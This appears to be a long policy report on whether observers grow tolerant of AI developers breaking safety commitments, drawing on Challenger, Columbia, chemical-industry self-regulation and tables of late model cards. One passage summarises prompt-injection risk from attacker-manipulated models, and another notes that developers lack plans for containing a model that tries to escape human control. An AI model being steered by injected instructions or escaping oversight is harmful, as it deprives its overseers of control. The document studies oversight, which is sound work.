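The clearest example is the "launch constraint" that NASA placed on the boosters in 1985 after serious O-ring damage. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed exception granted after that review. The project manager waived the constraint before every remaining flight that year without fixing the problem, which angered members of the commission because they thought he had ignored a ban on flying. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was also astonished to find the words "acceptable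 risk" on the booster charts and compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

Popular summaries often leave out this finding. For instance, Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Relaxing standards describes Challenger much better than ignoring safety protocols does.

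Vaughan also applies the idea to people who knowingly break rules, such as the executives in a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment. They knew they were breaking the law but thought they were behaving normally for their industry. To show that deviance has become normal in a group, an investigator needs evidence of how the group regarded its conduct at the time, not just a list of broken rules.

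Vaughan's finding does not fully excuse NASA. A rule that lets managers waive a safety constraint flight after flight gives little protection, and Vaughan thinks following the rules carefully made things worse by assuring everyone they had done all they could. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some merit, since his own objection shows that people in that culture could still see the danger. The other participants she sent her draft to accepted her interpretation, but they had some reason to welcome an account that blamed the organisation more than individuals.

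The theory gained support in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew. A piece of insulating foam had broken off during launch and damaged a wing. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classified this as an acceptable risk. The programme manager said of the foam, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigators adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but they did not confirm it independently, because she worked for them and wrote a chapter of their report. They also found that NASA had made some decisions about Columbia outside its own rules, so people followed the rules less closely in the second case than in the first.

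Vaughan argues that a penalty deters people only if they think they are doing something that might incur it, so it does not deter engineers who believe they are complying. She still thinks punishment is appropriate for holding people accountable. But if an organisation replaces the people responsible without changing its goals or structure, their successors will face the same pressures. A fine can even add to the competitive pressure that caused the problem.

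### Four other explanations

Several other processes can produce a gap between a standard and what people do. They call for different remedies, so it matters which one caused the gap.

| Process | Who changes | What changes | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | The group doing the work | What the group considers acceptable | Each decision takes the last accepted problem as its standard, and members think they are complying |
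| Decoupling | Possibly nobody | Possibly nothing, since the gap can exist from the start | Staff work by one set of rules and show outsiders another |
| Practical drift | Separate teams | Daily practice, while the written procedure stays the same | Teams depart from the procedure in different ways and do not know it |
| Regulatory capture | The regulator | Whose interests the regulator serves | Leniency toward firms the regulator depends on, but not toward others in similar cases |
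| Justified learning | Whoever sets or applies the standard | The estimate of the danger | New tests that could have shown the danger to be greater |

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, and keep those policies apart from their daily work. They called this decoupling. An AI developer would be decoupled if it published a safety framework to satisfy governments and its product teams never consulted it. NASA was different, because its engineers used the official procedure to decide whether to fly. To tell decoupling from normalisation of deviance, an investigator would need internal messages or testimony showing whether staff used the published policy to make decisions.

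The term "practical drift" comes from Scott Snook's 2000 book on the 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. In Snook's account, each unit had adapted the written procedures to suit its own work. The changes made sense locally but were dangerous in combination, because each unit assumed that the others still followed the procedures as written. At NASA, by contrast, practice mostly matched the written procedure, but the engineers' judgement of what damage was acceptable shifted. The two ideas overlap, and Vaughan cites Snook's book as evidence that gradual slides of this kind are common in disasters.

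Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, perhaps because its officials hope to work there or because it needs the industry's cooperation. A captured regulator may know that a company has broken a rule but go easy on it because strictness would harm the regulator's own interests, whereas someone who has normalised the conduct sees nothing to punish. Britain's AI Security Institute needs developers' permission to test their models, which is a reason to look for capture but does not show that it has happened.

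Justified learning is the hardest to separate from normalisation, because people who are normalising a danger usually think they are learning. NASA's engineers had tests, calculations and a record of 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. But even if each flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 48% (0.97 to the 24th power). The record was therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A trial to find the temperature at which the seals failed would have provided much better evidence, because it could have produced an unwelcome result.

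It also helps to know whether people ever tighten their standard after bad results, and whether they said beforehand what result would make them do so. A developer that relaxes a safeguard because "nothing has gone wrong" has learned little if it would not have noticed a failure. The case for relaxing it is much stronger if outside experts have tried hard to cause a failure and could not.

### From engineers to outside observers

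Vaughan writes at length about the people who were supposed to check NASA, mostly to explain why they did not see the problem. NASA's own safety offices depended on the agency for money, staff and authority. According to CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of Columbia, Congress set up an outside advisory panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel was independent but inspected NASA infrequently, and it learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had classified it as serious.

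NASA's safety offices are closer to an example of capture. After Challenger, the commission recommended a new headquarters office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw.

According to Vaughan, NASA's overseers failed because they lacked information or because the engineers' data persuaded them. She does not claim that they saw a series of clear violations and cared less about each successive one. But she recommends that regulators visit workplaces often, and writes that those "who are not seduced by the culture" bring fresh eyes, which implies that some are seduced.

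Her theory would extend to the people who watch AI developers only if four things were true. They would need a standard of their own, such as a watchdog's practice of objecting whenever a developer releases a model without a safety report. The same people, or successors who inherit their judgements, would have to see a series of similar departures. They would have to compare each new departure with the last one they tolerated. And they would have to come to see such departures as acceptable, rather than keep quiet because they were tired, afraid or powerless.

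NASA's engineers met these conditions easily, because they worked together and recorded every decision. The audiences of AI developers are scattered, and a state attorney general, a researcher at a rival company and a newspaper reporter never meet to declare a risk acceptable. They can still set precedents for one another, for example if a regulator excuses a late safety report because other companies' reports were late too. Vaughan's work shows only how this could happen, so any claim that it does happen needs its own evidence.

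Outsiders can also err in the other direction. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call before the launch, but only the seven who had opposed launching testified before the commission. The commission had three months to finish and searched its huge archive by keyword, so it read many documents out of context. After a disaster, people tend to notice every warning that preceded it and forget how many other warnings came to nothing. A fierce reaction to an AI developer after a serious incident may therefore reflect the harm more than the seriousness of the broken promise.

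### What accommodation means

Outsiders' beliefs are hard to observe, but their responses are often public. Accommodation has occurred when a group of observers responds less strongly to a departure than it did to an earlier one of the same kind and seriousness, and its response stays weaker when further such departures occur.

The main difficulty is holding everything else constant. The two departures being compared must be of the same kind, such as two late safety reports rather than a late report and a missing safeguard. The observers must have known about both departures and had the same power to respond. The comparison must also use the best evidence now available to judge how serious both were. If new research shows that a departure was never dangerous, a milder response to it is justified learning, not accommodation.

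Suppose a watchdog criticises nine of ten missing safety reports in one year and five of ten two years later. The drop would be accommodation if the later models were just as risky, and the watchdog knew about all ten cases and still had enough staff to respond. If half of the later cases were minor product updates, the watchdog may be applying the same standard as before.

The most direct sign of normalisation is that a departure draws a weaker response than a similar earlier one. Observers might publish a short comment where they once organised an open letter, or a regulator might send a letter where it once opened an investigation. One such pair of cases proves little, because an election or a bigger scandal can draw attention away from the later departure.

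Another sign is a lowered benchmark in the reasons people give for their judgements. Critics who used to compare a company's conduct with its promise might start comparing it with what other companies do, or might praise a developer for publishing a report weeks late when they once demanded it on the day of release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic compared xAI with other developers when he criticised it over Grok 4, but there is no earlier judgement to compare with his, so the example does not show that the benchmark has fallen. Where a change of benchmark can be found, it is good evidence because it does not depend on how much attention a story got.

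Silence is the weakest sign of accommodation. Observers may not have heard of the departure from the commitment, may have changed jobs, or may fear for their careers, as some OpenAI staff may have after the dismissals of October 2026. Silence suggests accommodation only when someone knew of the departure, had spoken out about a similar one before and could still speak freely.

Normalisation is one possible cause of accommodation. Observers may also respond less because they have given up, while still thinking the conduct is wrong. A company may also normalise its own departures while outsiders grow angrier about them, as happened with NASA after each accident.

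### Two uses of the idea for AI

In an essay in late 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, applied Vaughan's phrase to companies that build products on language models. As Willison summarises it, vendors treat the models' output as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences, although the models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker tries to manipulate them. Nothing bad usually happens, and vendors gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger warns that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

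This resembles the O-ring story in an important way, because people treat past success as a substitute for understanding the risk. But the passages Willison quotes do not record how any company made its decisions, so they do not show whether staff redefined a known danger as acceptable, never noticed it or accepted it for profit. The essay's standard is also what engineers know about the technology, so it applies whether or not a company has promised anything. Rehberger's argument would concern a published commitment only if a developer had promised, for example, to have a person approve certain actions and had then let the practice lapse.

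Willison's own worry is closer to the question of how outside observers respond. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until an attack does headline-grabbing economic damage. He is worried that attention never arrives, whereas accommodation requires early responses to be stronger than later ones.

The other example comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have replaced the safety standards of older industries with vaguer ones of their own. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who recommended that the risk from nuclear power be at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought experts should calculate such risks and a democratic society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

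They write that Google DeepMind's published framework treats "safety cases" as a way to set targets, whereas a safety case in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. They also criticise Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's documents for making claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving numbers or defining key words. By comparison, a safety function at the highest level of the engineering scale they cite may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

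Khlaaf and Myers West do not use Vaughan's term in their argument, and they describe something different from what she found. NASA moved away from its own earlier standard, whereas the AI developers had never adopted the nuclear industry's. The paper also does not accuse any company of breaking its framework, so it is evidence about weak promises rather than departures from them. They do predict that military use of unreliable AI will normalise poor performance and set a precedent for civilian systems such as policing and energy. This prediction is the part of the paper closest to accommodation, but they do not measure how regulators' responses have changed.

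Their argument does expose a limit of the definition. If observers accept a low standard from the start and respond equally strongly to every departure from it, no accommodation occurs, but the public may still be poorly protected.

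## What experiments and other industries show about tolerance and sanctions

AI safety frameworks are only about three years old, so most of the evidence on how outsiders react to repeated departures comes from experiments and other industries. Psychologists have tested how people judge misconduct that develops gradually or that they see repeatedly. Economists and management scholars have measured how companies behave after making voluntary promises and how much they lose when they break rules. The evidence on sanctions is much stronger than that on tolerance.

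### A famous experiment that failed to replicate

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people accept cheating more readily when it grows in small steps than when it starts suddenly. In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%.

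The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14 in round eleven. Both groups judged identical estimates from then on.

Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and took $5 from anyone who had approved a figure that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, against an average penalty of 50 cents if the estimate was that far off. The researchers wanted to put participants in a position like that of an auditor, who earns fees from a client but can get into serious trouble for overlooking fraud.

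Over the last six rounds, participants approved 52% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 24% after a sudden jump. In another version, the researchers paid participants only for correct judgments, and the rates were 19% and 3%. In a third version, participants estimated the money themselves at the end. Those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the other group, which suggests they had partly come to believe the inflated figures.

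Max Bazerman no longer stands by these results, which would fit the theory of normalisation well because each estimate seems to become the standard for the next, as O-ring damage did at NASA. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report where their data came from, that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original result of one representative study. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had the raw data, and that he did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

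Data Colada's *Clusterfake* alleged that four papers Gino co-wrote contained fabricated data. Gino has denied fraud, and Harvard dismissed her in 2025. The penny-jar paper is not one of the four, and a failed replication does not mean that anyone invented the results. It is still plausible that gradual change is harder to notice, but this paper is no longer good evidence for it.

### Hearing about the same wrongdoing again

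There is better evidence that people become slightly more lenient when they repeatedly hear about the same act. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. Participants rated wrongdoing as less unethical and less deserving of punishment when they had already read a description of it.

In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether people judge wrongdoing less harshly after repeatedly reading about it in daily life. They texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct for 15 days, repeating some more often than others. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight of these headlines and eight new ones on a scale where 100 meant extremely unethical. The repeated headlines averaged 79.4 and the new ones 80.9.

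The difference was about half as large as in the laboratory. It grew with each repetition, but by less each time. The researchers estimate that seeing a headline sixteen times instead of once lowers the rating by about 2.2 points. Most of the effect appeared to come from fading anger, and a smaller part from the wrongdoing seeming less unusual. Repetition also made the headlines, which were all false, seem more believable.

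A shift of one or two points in 100 is far too small to turn outrage into acceptance. The participants also saw the same act repeatedly, whereas accommodation would mean reacting less strongly to new departures from commitments. Their experience was closer to reading a fifth article about the attack on Hugging Face than to learning that a fifth company had published a safety report late.

Participants also had no duty to enforce anything. Effron found that the effect disappeared when participants were told to judge by reason rather than emotion. A regulator who applies written criteria may therefore be less susceptible to it than a newspaper reader, though neither paper tested regulators.

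### The chemical industry's promises without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that included six codes with more than 100 management practices. It made participation a condition of membership.

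As with AI safety frameworks, each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to verify. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

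*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the emissions figures that plants must report under federal law. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 160 companies belonged to the programme by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, based on the size of spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and type in each year, and scored each plant by how far above or below that level it was.

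Companies with high emissions for their type of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The results give no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and only uncertain evidence that it slowed them down.

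The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also say the comparison could be wrong if, for example, members reported their emissions more fully in 1990 or had already made the easiest improvements.

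They attribute the programme's failure to adverse selection, where dirty companies can join to look like clean ones, and moral hazard, where members can adopt the required procedures on paper and skip the expensive work. Members have little reason to do more, because the damage from a failure often falls on the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. Cunningham (1994) had already identified similar collective action problems in *Policing Pollution*, a study of the programme written for an Australian research council.

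In two later papers, published in 2013 with data up to 2001, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that accidents stop production and attract reporters, so companies have their own reasons to prevent them, while few people notice routine emissions.

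The industry tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable compared with other industries' practices. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Michael Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

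King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so the data can't show whether the audits reduced emissions. An auditor who checks a management system may also only confirm that a company has the right procedures, regardless of what its plants emit.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where a strong regulator backed a similar industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Twice, the institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute was more successful than its chemical counterpart, but it also had fewer members, and they competed less with one another, so the regulator may not explain the whole difference.

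### When companies follow through on self-policing

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined how regulators affect voluntary promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. A company that uses this scheme is in effect telling the agency that it polices itself. Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which kept that commitment and improved their compliance.

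Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

Surveillance helped and threats did not, likely because a company can escape a threat just by making a promise. Regular inspections continue after the promise, so the company still has to keep it.

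These findings are observational. Regulators choose which facilities to inspect, so closely watched facilities may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but cannot replace it. The result for companies with poor records is especially discouraging, because the public most needs those companies to improve.

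### Why customers punish some misconduct and ignore the rest

Inspections would matter less if companies lost enough business whenever they broke their promises. Finance professor Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues have used share prices to estimate these reputational losses.

To estimate how much misconduct damages a company's reputation, researchers first measure how far its shares fall when the news breaks, beyond what wider market movements would explain. From the resulting loss in the company's value, they subtract fines, legal settlements and similar costs. If the company had exaggerated its profits, they also subtract the part of the share price that was never justified. They attribute the remainder to lost reputation, meaning that investors expect customers to leave and lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

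Suppose a scandal cuts a company's value by $800 million. If investors expect $300 million in legal costs and the shares had been overvalued by $200 million, the remaining $300 million is the reputational loss.

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method to 585 companies that faced US enforcement for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the misstatement was revealed. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the additional loss and lost reputation for $2.71.

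The results for pollution were very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, leaving little or nothing to attribute to reputation.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same contrast among British companies penalised for breaking financial rules. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only misconduct that harmed customers or investors, rather than third parties, caused them.

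The difference is who can retaliate. A cheated customer expects to be cheated again and buys elsewhere. People who live downwind of a factory usually buy nothing from it, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Its customers still get the same product at the same price. The neighbours need a court or a regulator to make the factory pay for the harm.

The method's estimate of lost reputation also includes the effect of anything else investors learn from the news, such as that the managers are incompetent. The studies cover only misconduct that came to light, and the method requires a share price, so nobody could have used it on Anthropic before it listed its shares in November 2026. But the contrast between customers and third parties is more convincing than any single estimate because it appears in two countries and in different kinds of misconduct.

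### How American auditors lost the right to police themselves

Mild enforcement can also end within months, as it did for American auditors in 2002. Until then, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work under a system run by their own profession, and none had ever failed a review. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. The firms and their supporters in Congress resisted, and the SEC settled for a much weaker rule that relied largely on disclosure.

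The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. About a month after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, a rival firm, completed its review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

Congress was still debating reforms when the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud in June 2002. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created an independent board that inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, a ban the SEC had tried to impose two years earlier.

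Andersen collapsed even faster. In June 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and that summer it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

The conflict of interest was public knowledge in 2000. Congress acted once two huge frauds had cost shareholders and employees their savings, so its earlier mildness was a poor guide to how it would respond to a disaster. But the case is famous because the law changed, so it doesn't show how many scandals lead to no reform. Most of the victims were also investors, whom companies and politicians have strong reasons to listen to.

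### What this predicts for AI safety promises

Safety frameworks mainly protect people who have no dealings with the developer. A business that uses an AI model to write software gains little directly from safeguards against biological weapons. Karpoff's findings therefore predict that a developer that breaks a promise about catastrophic risk will lose few customers and suffer little unless the law penalizes it. It should suffer more for breaking a promise about honesty or the privacy of users' data, because that harms its customers.

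AI developers could be an exception if business customers take a broken safety promise as a sign that the company would deceive them too. A company could also lose skilled researchers who care about risks to the public, even if no customer left.

The history of Responsible Care suggests that AI developers that sign a voluntary agreement without sanctions will not, on average, improve faster than those that refuse. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies that had joined the program with those that had not only because federal law made every large plant report its emissions in the same form. AI developers choose many of their own tests, so a comparable study of them would be much harder.

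If Short and Toffel's results apply to AI, California's SB 53 will work better when officials regularly check what developers do than when they wait for a watchdog to complain. Promises that companies make under pressure also deserve extra scrutiny. For example, California was investigating OpenAI when the company signed the White House accord of September 2026.

Going by the experiments on repetition, public anger should fade slightly as people keep hearing about the same incident. A more important question is whether the few people who check safety frameworks would overlook a gradual weakening of them, and the penny-jar study can no longer help answer it.

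The auditors' case suggests that a long period of weak enforcement could end quickly after a disaster with many identifiable victims. Developers that expect this have some reason to keep their promises even while nobody punishes departures. But the stricter rules that followed would not help the people harmed in the first disaster.

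## Do responses grow more tolerant? The argument step by step

The case that people are becoming more tolerant of broken AI safety promises has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers keep departing from their commitments in the same ways, for example by publishing safety reports late.
2. Later departures meet a weaker response than earlier ones of similar seriousness, or critics judge them by a lower standard.
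3. Critics respond less because they have got used to such departures or have an interest in excusing them, and not because they have learned that the risk is smaller than they thought.
4. Observers are therefore accommodating departures.

If the second premise is false, nobody has become more tolerant. If it is true but the third is false, the milder response may be sensible.

### Who makes the argument

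The critics who come closest to this argument write mainly about companies rather than the people watching them. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, finds that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model, and predicts that when companies write their own rules, those rules will converge on the weakest ones. After Anthropic's February 2026 revision, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives".

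Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic later dropped its general promise to pause, which fits the prediction, although "easily" was too strong if the change took Holden Karnofsky a year of hard work.

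Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public pressure could make companies keep such policies. They pointed out that Meta had published none at the time and had hardly suffered for it. But they were predicting a weak response from the start, whereas accommodation requires a response that was once stronger. Tegmark expects the public to become less tolerant. He told Axios that anger about chatbots harming children had united left and right, and that laws on this could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".

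These critics therefore support the first premise and offer a reason for companies' behaviour, but the second premise needs its own evidence.

Critics of the argument mostly dispute its first premise. Karnofsky denies that loosening a promise is bad in itself, so he thinks many of the supposed departures deserve no punishment. When Google was accused of breaking its commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, it told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on them was "inaccurate".

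### Late and missing safety reports

Late system cards are the best test of the second premise, because the departures are similar and anyone can measure the delay. In the table, a response is weak if one or two outlets or groups noted the problem, moderate if several critics objected and the national press covered it, and strong if legislators or law enforcement officials acted.

| Model and release date | Delay | Who responded | Strength | Result |
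|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 22 days | Press, policy experts, PauseAI, 63 British legislators | Strong | A short card, then fuller reports |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No card | Journalists, in passing | Weak | None |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Until August | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, national press | Moderate | A card in August |
| xAI's Grok 4.20, March 2026 | 28 days | Nobody known | None | A card on 7 April |
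| xAI's Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 5 days | One news site | Weak | A card on 14 July |
| xAI's Grok 4.6, August 2026 | No card at launch | The same news site | Weak | A card, later |

Google received the strongest response and then published more. Two weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune (2025) reported that its model card was missing. When Google published a six-page card a week later, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called its safety information "meager". In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) stated that it contained more essential information than earlier cards, and the company also published a separate report on the model's most severe risks. This improvement left critics of Google's model cards with less to complain about, though their criticism may not have caused it.

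The responses to the four xAI releases look more like accommodation. Researchers at two rivals publicly rebuked xAI over Grok 4. AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* gives 10 March 2026 as the date Grok 4.20 was released to developers, four weeks before the date on its model card. That delay was six days longer than Google's the year before, but no comparable criticism of it has come to light.

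xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, then released Grok 4.5, which it called its smartest model yet, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The only known complaint about the missing card came from Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, on the website Forkast. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates the next release to 12 August, and Forkast again reported that there was no card. Forkast calls its writers "minds", which suggests that AI wrote both articles. If so, they are poor evidence that any person still cared.

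The later delays were arguably more serious legally, because SB 53 now requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. A late card does not prove a violation, since xAI could have published the required information in another document. Still, watchdogs had better reason to object in 2026 than in 2025, and none is known to have done so.

Other differences between the cases weaken the comparison. When xAI released Grok 4, it had never published a model card and did not say whether it would, while by 2026 people could expect one to follow. Five days is a much shorter delay than several weeks. The British legislators' letter to Google was PauseAI's idea, so a change in that one group's priorities could alone explain why no legislators wrote to xAI in 2026.

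Four releases by one company are also too few to establish a trend. Even if the strength of the responses were unrelated to their order, the strongest of the four would come first one time in four.

### Weakened promises and disputed compliance

The other two kinds of departure do not show the same decline:

| Date | Departure | Who responded | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakened promises** | | | | |
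| March–May 2025 | Anthropic stops defining the next safety level in advance and narrows its security standard | The newsletter Obsolete | Weak | Anthropic defended the change |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards if a rival does | Critics, national press | Moderate | The clause remained |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | TIME, policy researchers, Tegmark, many commentators | Moderate | The change stood |
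| June 2026 | xAI drops its numerical limit on dishonesty | Nobody known | None | The change stood |
| **Disputed compliance** | | | | |
| August 2025 | xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 above its honesty limit | AI Lab Watch, The Information | Weak | xAI later met the limit, then dropped it |
| February 2026 | Google updates Deep Think without publishing new evaluations | The Midas Project | Weak | Google said it had tested the update |
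| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards | The Midas Project, Encode, national press | Moderate | No known penalty |
| July 2026 | OpenAI allegedly lacks the monitoring its framework describes | Attorneys general | Strong | California's lawsuit is pending |

Anthropic is the only developer with two entries under weakened promises. It drew much more criticism for weakening its promise to pause than it had for earlier weakening its promise to define a level. This is the opposite of what the second premise predicts, though the promise to pause was also far more important. Responses to disputed compliance also became stronger, mostly because of the attack on Hugging Face.

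The drop to no known response in June 2026 concerns xAI, and so does the lack of reaction to Grok 4.20's card. People may have stopped expecting much of xAI. That would make them more tolerant of one company, and they could still be harsher towards Anthropic, whose reputation depends on safety.

Comparing the same observer at different times removes some of these difficulties. The Midas Project objected in February 2025 when most Seoul signatories fell short. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the group noticed xAI's missed deadline that May. A year after its first complaint, the group accused OpenAI of violating state law. It has not become milder, although it could not have made that accusation before SB 53 took effect.

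The Future of Life Institute also graded companies more than once, and it kept most of its indicators the same between its December 2025 and July 2026 indices. Of the eight companies it graded both times, four received a lower grade, three the same grade and one a higher grade. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December results. The July results were no more favorable overall, and the public radio station WBUR covered them in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

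The Future of Life Institute's advice is better evidence than its grades because it shows which standard the institute applied. In July 2026 the institute told Anthropic to reverse its retreat from the promise to pause, and told Google DeepMind to reverse its own "backsliding". It was still judging both companies by their earlier promises, five months after Anthropic had replaced its own. If the institute had lowered its standard, it would have only compared Anthropic with its competitors, and Anthropic again had the highest grade.

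However, these two organisations exist to criticise AI developers, so they are the observers least likely to become tolerant. Researchers at rival companies, general reporters and legislators have other work to do, and no one has tracked how they respond to similar departures over time.

### The departures that never enter the table

Most known departures came to light because someone objected to them, so a list of them makes the response look stronger and steadier than it was.

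Suppose developers depart from their commitments ten times in one year, and critics object to eight of them. The next year there are ten more departures, and critics object to three. The response rate has fallen from 80% to 30%. But if the press reports only the departures that critics object to, a researcher who collects cases from news reports will find eight in the first year and three in the second, with an objection to every one. It will look as if critics are as vigilant as ever and companies are behaving better.

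If observers became completely tolerant, such a list would be empty. The late card for Grok 4.20 is in the table only because the model's release date and the date on the card are both public. If a company quietly failed to apply a safeguard, there would be no such public record.

Even specialists miss breaches. Gallagher discusses xAI's breach with Grok Code Fast 1 and then moves on to Grok 4.1, but leaves out the clearer breach with Grok 4 Fast.

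Developers may also decline to make safety commitments in the first place. Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, found that most of five leading developers had published no plan for containing a model that tries to escape human control. Inc. Russia quotes the lawyer Lily Li, who thinks legal risk is one reason, since a company that fails to keep a very specific public promise may face a lawsuit for false advertising. Tougher enforcement could therefore reduce the number of departures by leading companies to promise less, and anyone counting departures would mistake this for progress.

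### Other explanations for the pattern

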